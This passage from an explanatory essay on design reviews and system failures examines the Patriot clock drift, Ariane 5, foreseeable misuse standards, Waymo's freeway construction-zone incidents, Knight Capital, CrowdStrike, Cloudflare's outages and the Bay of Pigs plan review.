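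| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At Mach 5, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Skeel pointed out a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by almost the same amount, most of the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. For two pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves two millimetres.

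According to Skeel, the error stopped cancelling because programmers had improved the software. To cope with fast missiles, they wrote a more accurate routine for converting the clock's count. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an old-style time from a new-style one. After 100 hours, two pulses one second apart would give

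360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

Either conversion would have been accurate enough if the program had used it everywhere. Skeel does not name his source for this account, and GAO's auditors, who examined the code, do not mention it. But it explains why the drift mattered, which GAO's account does not. If he is right, a reviewer of the original program could have noticed the rounding error and correctly judged it harmless. The later change made the error dangerous, and to catch that, a reviewer would have had to check every place in the program that used the time.

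### Two weeks of warning

The Army originally meant the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2. Crews would move it often to avoid detection and run it for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army generally put the batteries in permanent positions to defend bases and cities against missiles more than twice as fast.

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. US commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data showing the 20% shift. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software, and released the new version on 16 February.

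They also assumed that the Israelis were unusual and that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They therefore never used the data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it lost its targets, although the calculation is simple (8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours). On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

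According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the technicians considered fixing the problem less important than the other improvements they were making. The programme office later explained that "no prior related tracking problems had been seen", even though a tracking problem had prompted the correction.

According to Army documents, the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. GAO reports that it reached Dhahran on 26 February. Both could be true, since GAO attributes the delay to wartime transport. Installing the software also required shutting a battery down for an hour or two.

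It is uncertain whether any of this would have saved the soldiers. Army investigators called the software error the most likely explanation but thought nobody would ever know the exact cause. Skeel also mentions serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Still, the Army had a clear warning for two weeks. The project office knew about the drift and could have learned how long the crews were running their systems by asking them.

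### Ariane 5 and the trajectory of Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a guidance unit that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The inertial reference unit measures how the rocket is moving. Part of its software aligns the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

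During those 40 seconds the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can only lie between −32,768 and 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the value had reached at most 10,000 on Ariane 4 (an invented figure), it could have tripled and still fit, but a fivefold increase would have taken it to 50,000.

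The programmers had analysed the conversions for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer's workload was limited to 80%, and because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin. For the variable that caused the failure, this reasoning was sound on Ariane 4's trajectory, but the board found no sign that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's. There was also so much documentation that an outside reviewer would have struggled to find the justification.

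The failure then spread in a few steps:

1. The conversion failed in the backup guidance unit, which shut itself down as its specification required.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed in the same way.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the forces of the air tore the rocket apart.

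The backup unit on Ariane 5 could protect well against independent random breakdowns, but not against a number the software could not convert. Both units had identical hardware and software and measured the same flight, so any such number would make both fail. The board blamed an engineering culture that planned only for random hardware failures and treated software as correct until someone showed otherwise. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

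### Why the tests left out the flight

Two decisions that each looked reasonable on its own kept the tests from exposing the error. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, and the supplier tested the unit against that specification. The tests were otherwise rigorous, but they never included Ariane 5's trajectory.

The partners also ran many simulations of the complete flight that did include the trajectory. They had planned to connect the real guidance units, but in 1992 they decided to simulate them in software. One reason was that the supplier's tests would already have qualified the real unit. Others were technical, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the partners should have given up some precision to test the whole system. After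 the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The board called the review process a contributory factor, but acknowledged that reviews had caught thousands of other problems and that errors like this one are hard to spot. It wanted future reviewers to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". It also asked engineers to list the assumptions built into the code and to state the limits on each unit's use. The board thought that stating these limits would have shown that the unit did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory.

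Ariane 5 is a clearer case than the Patriot because its engineers had calculated the new trajectory themselves, whereas the Army had to guess how crews would behave. Anyone who compared the old code's limit with the new rocket's speed could have seen the flaw on paper, but no document required a reviewer to make that comparison. Ariane 4's record was misleading because the slower rocket never produced a number above that limit, much as the Therac-20's interlocks had hidden a software fault.

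### Which uses must a reviewer consider?

Nobody can review a design against every possible condition, so standards and laws often use the idea of foreseeable misuse to narrow down which ones count. ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2019), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The misuse may be deliberate or accidental, and by professionals or lay people.

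The standard doesn't apply to missiles, but Alpha Battery's 100 hours of continuous operation would probably have met its definition of foreseeable misuse, because people under attack can be expected to leave their air defences switched on. Ariane 5 fits the definition badly because nobody misused the guidance unit. The engineers ran it under operating conditions that its specification did not mention.

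The boundaries of the definition are also unclear. Medical device standards have a separate category of abnormal use, which covers sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms because they distract people. But people very predictably switch off annoying alarms, so a reviewer could defend putting this case in either category.

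The EU AI Act has a similar but broader definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* covers use outside an AI system's intended purpose that could result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Covering interactions matters because two AI systems could cause harm together without a person misusing either. The intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions, so a company cannot promote a use in its sales material and then call it misuse.

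The EU AI Act in effect defines foreseeable misuse as misuse that someone could reasonably foresee. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists the term among concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers. Courts can settle the meaning of a word like "reasonable" over many cases, but an engineer has to decide what to test before the product goes on sale.

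### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with hazards in self-driving cars when nothing has broken. A car may be dangerous because its specification is incomplete, or because its sensors or software are not good enough for the conditions they encounter. The standard calls the circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour a triggering condition. Foreseeable misuse can be one, as when a driver switches on a system meant for motorways in a city and the car ignores a stop sign.

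As Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains, the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The examples here are invented:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following traffic on a dry, open road | A lane closure that the software misread in a test |
| Unknown | A road sign nobody considered, which the car would handle properly | A road sign nobody considered, which the car would misread |

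Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the software or restricting where the car can drive. They have to find unknown ones first, so they search for them with simulations and long road tests. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says developers have to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

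The second proof takes a lot of driving. The rule of thumb that gave an upper limit of 3/171 for the shuttle's joints applies here too. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a dangerous event, the upper limit on the rate of such events, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n* per mile. Showing that they happen less than once in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without one. The result holds only if the roads stay similar and nobody makes important changes to the software.

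The table does not show who knows about a scenario. An office in Alabama knew about the Patriot's drift from 11 February, but the crew in Dhahran did not. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a chapter that would have been relevant to the Patriot, on how engineers monitor incidents and decide how to respond once a system is in use.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes the preparation, which included millions of miles of tests on public, closed and simulated roads, and protocols that Waymo worked out with the California Highway Patrol.

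In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software had failed to recognise the construction, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

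The problem continued after the update. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two more incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

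Construction closures were foreseeable, since every freeway has them. By November, Waymo also knew they were an unsafe scenario, had described it to the regulator, and believed it had fixed it. Exactly how the failure would happen was harder to predict. A car that drives between cones to avoid another hazard is following a rule that works well elsewhere, and a reviewer could easily approve both "avoid hazards" and "stay out of closed lanes" without asking which should take priority.

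Police holding back traffic is less common, but it should have been on the list, because it is an ordinary technique used by officers from the agency that had helped Waymo prepare. The June update improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it might not have helped on an open stretch of I-280. Waymo's cars had also had trouble with familiar situations before. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction recall as Waymo's sixth, after earlier ones for flooded roads and stopped school buses.

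According to company figures reported by Potter, Waymo's cars driving without a human at the wheel have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. Even if these figures somewhat overstate the difference, they are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they mostly drive.

The crash figures are much weaker evidence about closed freeway lanes. The freeway service was about a year old, with a five-week pause, and ran in only five areas, so it could be much riskier than the rest without changing the total much. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injury, so it would not appear in the crash figures. But a car at freeway speed in a closed lane could kill road workers. The DMV's order fits both kinds of evidence, because it stopped driverless freeway trips and left the city service running.

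### Limits instead of lists

Knowing the outcome makes it easy to say that Waymo should have considered traffic breaks and that the Army should have asked about running times. Almost anything looks foreseeable once someone has named it, and experiments have measured the size of this effect. Before the attack at Dhahran, a reviewer could have listed sand, heat, jamming, tired crews, worn cables and hundreds of other possible problems along with the clock. No design would pass if its designer had to deal with every problem that somebody could have named.

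In practice, designers can state the conditions under which they have shown that a system works, make it detect when it leaves them, and give it something safe to do when that happens, rather than try to list every danger. In ISO 21448, the operational design domain is the set of conditions for which developers have specified the system, a fallback is the response when it can't continue normally, and a minimal risk condition is the state the system should then reach, such as a car parked on the shoulder.

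The Army could easily have limited the Patriot to running times it had tested. Suppose it had never tested one for longer than eight hours. It could have ordered crews to restart the system every eight hours and added a timer to remind them. Nobody would have needed to understand binary fractions to set this rule, and the three restarts a day would have taken at most four and a half minutes in total.

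Ariane 5 is a more difficult case because its software did detect that a number was out of range. It responded by shutting down the guidance unit, but a rocket cannot stop safely in flight. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead. A safe response has to suit the whole vehicle, and the specification addressed only the unit.

For Waymo, the hard part is detecting that a car has left its permitted conditions. A car that fails to recognise a closure has no reason to slow down or stop, and stopping in a live freeway lane is also dangerous. Information from outside the car can help with both problems. The June changes included better identification of planned construction zones, so that cars can avoid them without recognising the cones. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes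 rules that allow an area to be closed to driverless cars during a public safety incident and require any car already inside to leave.

Someone still has to choose which conditions to limit. A Waymo filing presents the operating domain that the California DMV approved in November 2025 as a statement and a map, but a map cannot show a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. Running time, speed and temperature are fairly obvious choices for almost any machine, and a designer can limit them without predicting what would go wrong beyond those limits. Limits also make a system less useful, so people will be tempted to exceed them, and a Patriot crew expecting a Scud at any moment might well have put off the restart.

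## Knight Capital: when the running system is not the one that was prepared

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital flooded the US market with unintended orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. Its engineers had prepared new code for all eight of the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one during the upgrade, and it was still running old code when trading opened. The running system therefore differed from the one they had prepared, as with the substituted pump in the water tank example.

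The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the company. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### A reused flag

Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' "parent" orders and filled them by sending "child" orders to exchanges. An old function of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded so that it knew when to stop. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and each child order was for 100, the count would reach 1,000 after ten trades and Power Peg would send no more. The fault developed over nine years:

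1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where a flag on an incoming order could still switch it on.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code, to use it in another application. They did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full.
3. In 2012 engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused Power Peg's flag. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would switch on only the new function.
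4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician did not copy it to the eighth.

The plan to reuse the flag was sound if every server received the new code. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored or rejected the orders it didn't recognise. A reviewer could have noticed from the plan alone that it depended on a complete installation, but the SEC does not report whether anyone reviewed this part of the design.

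### The eighth server

Nobody reviewed the installation, so the missed server was not a reviewer's oversight. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the router's group had none, and no rule required a second technician to check the work. The SEC thinks a simple double-check could have prevented the accident. This seems right, because comparing the software on eight servers is much easier than finding a race condition in the Therac-25.

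Knight used a staged rollout, which puts a change into use in growing steps, with a chance to stop after each. But orders carrying the flag began to arrive only on 1 August, when the exchange's programme started. Until then, the eighth server handled ordinary orders as it always had, and the new function on the other seven went unused. Knight could have watched all eight servers closely during the rollout without seeing a problem.

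In its quarterly report, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the company blamed software installed "that day". The SEC's later, more detailed chronology makes it harder to blame the accident on a rushed installation that morning.

Google had a similar failure in June 2025. According to its incident report (excerpted in Willison, 2025), Google had installed new code region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. Such a change arrived on 12 June, spread worldwide within seconds, and crashed the service in every region.

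### Forty-five minutes of trading

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The text would also have meant little to anyone who had joined the company after it retired Power Peg in 2003.

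When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded those orders as filled but did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and having to buy back about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold.

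Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but it was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy.

While looking for the cause, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This brought Power Peg back on those servers too, and more incoming orders set it off. Returning to the last working version is a normal response to a bad upgrade, but the old version had worked before the upgrade only because no orders carried the flag that activated Power Peg.

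Most of the trades stood. According to The Trade, the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six. Knight Capital later put the cost at $461.1 million. To stay in business, it raised $400 million on 6 August by issuing new shares, and it merged with another trading firm the following year.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

Someone who had never heard of Power Peg could still have contained the loss with runtime limits, which stop or restrict a system while it is running if some measured quantity passes a set value. Knight had parts of several such limits:

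| What to limit | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Orders leaving the router | Checks on orders before they reached the router | A comparison of the orders going out with those that had come in |
| The router's behaviour | No automatic stop | A halt when its activity became abnormal |
| The account where the shares piled up | A $2 million limit | A link that blocked new orders at the limit |
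| The whole firm's exposure | Limits for some trading groups, which ignored orders not yet filled | A firm-wide limit that included those orders and blocked new ones |
| Time spent connected to the market during a fault | Technicians' judgement on the day | A rule for when to disconnect |

Knight also capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

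Stopping at the $2 million limit could have kept the loss to roughly $140,000. The unwanted purchases and sales came to $6.65 billion over 2,700 seconds, or about $2.5 million a second, so at a steady pace the account would have passed its limit in under a second. The final loss was about 7% of the total position, and the estimate applies the same percentage to $2 million.

A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading, which harms customers whose orders go unfilled. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had a similar automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, which stopped trading when losses passed a set amount.

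Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight changed that desk's system and added a checklist item, but did not ask what would stop any of its systems from sending bad orders.

Knight had reviewed its risk controls, unlike the installation. Since 2010 an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset capital limits. Knight's staff compared their controls with the rule and concluded that the controls complied. The assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The reviewers could have seen this weakness but missed it. Eight senior employees certified compliance before the chief executive signed in March 2012.

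The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said that brokers must ask of each component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Engineers ask much the same question about each part in an FMEA. A row for "router sends too many orders" would have led them to most of the missing limits.

The engineer John Allspaw argues in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) that the SEC's order should not be treated as an explanation of the accident, because it lists what people failed to do but not why their actions made sense to them. It omits, for example, why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. Allspaw also thinks that words like "reasonably designed" get their meaning only after an accident. A reader identified as JC replied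 that this was not hindsight, because even before the accident the rule had called for limits on orders at the market gateway.

Allspaw is right that the SEC's order contains little about how the technicians saw the situation, and that gap matters to anyone designing a better installation procedure. JC has the stronger argument about the limits. The SEC left the thresholds to each broker, but Knight had chosen a $2 million limit for the account and had not connected it to anything that could stop a trading order.

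### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at hospitals, airlines and other organisations. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The update was a settings file that specified which suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for.

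The definition behind these settings had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This did no harm for months because every file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. Then one of the new settings required a specific match in that field, and the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist.

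CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes several checks before the failure: engineers ran a stress test in March, four earlier sets of settings worked in customers' machines, and a program called the Content Validator approved the new file. But the automated tests and the first releases had used wildcards in the last field, so they did not show what would happen without one. The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. Someone could have found the mismatch on paper by comparing that number with the number the sensor actually supplied, and the company now makes that comparison automatically.

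CrowdStrike did not test the new file by running it in the sensor. It ran that test once for each new type of setting, then relied on the validator for later files. It released changes to the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to settings, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

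A staged rollout would probably have worked in this case, unlike at Knight. The fault appeared the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of notification, so the first few machines would have crashed while most customers still had the old file. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

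A runtime limit could have prevented the crashes even with the faulty file on every machine. CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the last value it has. The company now also tests every new file and releases settings in stages.

### Cloudflare: a limit without a safe response

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites. On 18 November 2025, many of them showed error pages for about three hours, although a runtime limit in Cloudflare's network worked as programmed.

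Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to its system for telling bots from human visitors. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file of "features", the traits the system uses to identify bots, and sent it to every machine in the network. At 11:05 that morning, engineers began changing the database's permissions to make access safer. The change made a second set of tables visible to the query. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that only one set would be visible and had not specified which to use, so the query now returned duplicate entries.

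The software on each machine reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare had been using about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. The number of features must therefore have more than tripled, although Cloudflare describes the file as doubled in size. The program had no instructions for handling a file that was too long, so it crashed and web traffic stopped.

The fault was harder to diagnose because Cloudflare's engineers were rolling out the database change gradually. The query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, so a bad file could be followed by a good one five minutes later. The network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence, and the team at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an older file.

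Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how new software had to pass several gates, starting with employees' traffic, and would be withdrawn automatically if something looked wrong. Configuration files skipped these gates. The machines also accepted the feature file without the checks they would have applied to a customer's input, because it came from Cloudflare itself. The company changed the database permissions in stages, but the file altered by that change went everywhere at once.

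The 200-feature limit was reasonable, since a program that uses unlimited memory can also bring down a machine. As with Ariane 5's guidance unit, the flaw was in how the software responded to a number that it had detected was too large. Cloudflare says the machines should have fallen back on safe default settings and let traffic through, even though bot detection would have been somewhat worse. A fallback can also do harm. An older version of the software, which some customers were using, didn't crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people.

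Emergency controls need testing too. On 5 December 2025, a second outage hit 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, on a type of rule they had never applied it to. According to Cloudflare, the switch skipped the rule correctly, but the software then hit an error while processing the results. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly favours kill switches, which had helped Cloudflare in earlier incidents.

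In its final report on the repairs, Cloudflare (2026) says it now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and automatically withdraws them if something fails. A machine that cannot read a new feature file keeps the old one. AI reviewers also check the company's code against engineering rules that Cloudflare says would have stopped both outages before the code went into use. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because engineers wrote them with the two outages in mind. Keeping the old file is a more general safeguard, since it can protect the network from an unreadable file whatever the cause.

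## The Bay of Pigs and public programmes: plans that passed staff review

Military plans can also change between review and execution. On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, recruited and trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Within three days Castro's forces had captured nearly all of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had reviewed an earlier version of the plan in February and judged that it had a "fair chance" of success. By April the landing site, the air strikes and the escape route had all changed.

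### What the Joint Chiefs had to judge

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a programme to build up guerrilla groups inside Cuba. That November the CIA switched the plan to a landing by an armed brigade, and later chose a site near Trinidad, a town on the south coast. In January 1961 the new president, John F. Kennedy, told the Defense Department to review the plan.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan* covers only whether the military part was feasible. The officers who prepared it had learned about the brigade from a CIA briefing and had not seen it for themselves. They attached several conditions to their judgement:

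- The air strikes should succeed if they achieved surprise and the CIA was right about Cuba's air defences.
- The landing should succeed even against light opposition, but supplies would run short against "moderate, determined resistance". Only 18 of the brigade's 826 men had logistics jobs.
- The Cuban army would probably need about four days to mount a coordinated attack. It could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or large reinforcements arrived.

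Success therefore depended on an uprising, which the Chiefs classed as a political matter. They expected some local support but could not estimate how much. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Air Force chief, Thomas White, had told his colleagues in January that he saw little hope of a successful uprising. General David Gray, head of the working group on Cuba, had also advised that only open US intervention was certain to remove Castro.

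### What "fair chance" meant

The Chiefs concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" and could contribute to Castro's overthrow even if it fell short. General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff, had suggested the word "fair" in a conversation with Gray, who agreed. When Wheeler wanted something more, Gray put the odds at 30 in favour and 70 against. Wheeler did not pass them on, and the history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concludes that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, very likely did not realize that "fair" meant probable failure.

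It is also unclear which outcome "fair chance" described. The evaluation's last paragraph applies the phrase to one of three objectives, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* instead makes the fair chance conditional on significant local support within two days. If the chance of success was 30% with that support and close to zero without it, and support was as likely as not, the overall chance was only about 15%.

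Intelligence analysts already knew that vague words for probability cause misunderstandings. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies later adopted a standard scale on which a 30% chance is "unlikely", and McNamara would probably have reacted differently had he been told the plan was "unlikely to succeed".

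Numerical estimates help only if reviewers combine them. In late February three officers inspected the brigade, and the one who assessed its air operations put the odds against surprise at 85 to 15. He also thought the attack would fail without surprise. If he was right about both, the chance of success was at most 15%, half of Gray's figure. The Chiefs called the inspectors' findings generally valid but still expected initial success because Castro would not know where the brigade would land. The later inquiry found that the landing achieved tactical surprise, so the 85-to-15 estimate may have been too pessimistic.

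### What changed after the evaluation

On 11 March Kennedy rejected the Trinidad plan as too spectacular. He wanted a quiet landing, preferably at night, that the United States could plausibly deny having organized. The State Department wanted the brigade to capture an airfield so that its bombers could appear to be flying from Cuba. Within days the CIA proposed three alternatives, including one at the Bay of Pigs, on the swampy Zapata peninsula about 80 miles west of Trinidad.

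The Joint Chiefs approved their staff's evaluation of three alternatives to the Trinidad plan after a 20-minute briefing, though their officers had briefed them individually beforehand. The Chiefs rated Zapata the best of the three but considered none as good as Trinidad. McNamara mistakenly thought they preferred Zapata to Trinidad.

The new site at Zapata also removed the escape route. Near Trinidad, a defeated brigade could have joined guerrillas in the mountains. Senior officials believed the brigade could turn to guerrilla warfare at Zapata too, but the CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) acknowledges that it had no guerrilla training as a unit, although its officers and some early recruits did. The brigade's leaders had discussed withdrawing into the swamp but showed little interest in planning for defeat.

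The original air plan called for strikes to neutralize Castro's air force the day before the landing. In April officials settled on a small raid two days before the landing, which they could attribute to Cuban defectors. The main strikes would follow at dawn on the day of the landing. The raid is known to have destroyed only five aircraft, and the cover story soon began to lose credibility at the United Nations. On the evening of 16 April Kennedy cancelled the dawn strikes.

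| What the February evaluation assumed | What happened in April |
|---|---|
| Air strikes would neutralize Castro's air force | Surviving planes sank a ship carrying ten days of ammunition |
| A coordinated Cuban attack would take about four days | Castro had about 20,000 troops, with tanks and artillery, in place by the second day |
| A defeated brigade could join guerrillas in the mountains | Cuban troops surrounded it between a swamp and the sea |
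| Lasting success would need an uprising or large reinforcements | Neither came |

The Chiefs discussed changes to the Zapata plan four times after 15 March, but they received the final version only two days before the landing and did not review it as a group. As with the bolts at Citicorp Center, each change looked manageable to the people considering it. The February evaluation listed most of the weaknesses that later mattered, but nobody checked whether its conditions still held.

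In January Colonel Jack Hawkins, the project's military planner, wrote that leaving Castro's aircraft intact would be "courting disaster", and he recommended abandoning the operation if policy ruled out adequate air support. But the call cancelling the strikes came at about 9:30 p.m. on 16 April, after the noon deadline for turning back the main landing. Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, and Charles Cabell, the agency's deputy director, protested to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk. Rusk offered to let them telephone the president, and they declined.

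### Two official explanations

Kennedy appointed a Cuba Study Group under General Maxwell Taylor to investigate. Its *Immediate Causes of Failure of the Operation Zapata* (1961) names a shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause and traces it to air attacks on the supply ships. Those attacks succeeded because efforts to hide the US role had restricted the brigade's aircraft, bases and targets. The group thought that cancelling the dawn strikes was probably the most serious restriction.

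The Cuba Study Group also criticized the Chiefs for reviewing the changes piecemeal and giving others the impression that they approved. General Lyman Lemnitzer, their chairman, insisted that they had only appraised the plan and had no authority to approve it. A NASA design review ends with an official signing a decision, but nobody had asked the Chiefs to approve or reject the plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, testified that they had met their formal responsibility but not their moral one. He had wanted a written plan to study and regretted relying on briefings.

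Kirkpatrick (1961), the CIA's inspector general, concentrated on the agency in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*. He warned against treating the cancelled air strikes as the chief cause of the failure, because the president might never have had to decide about them if the project had been better run, and because Castro might have crushed 1,500 men anyway. He blamed poor organization and staffing, and noted that the agency's own Project Review Committee never examined the operation. Of the project's 42 main operational officers, 9 ranked in the lowest tenth of their grade, about twice the number expected by chance.

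Kirkpatrick also found that the CIA had no intelligence showing that large numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes declassified records. Bissell's office disputed his conclusions. In his own report, Hawkins blamed political restrictions and wrote that cancelling the strikes had doomed the operation.

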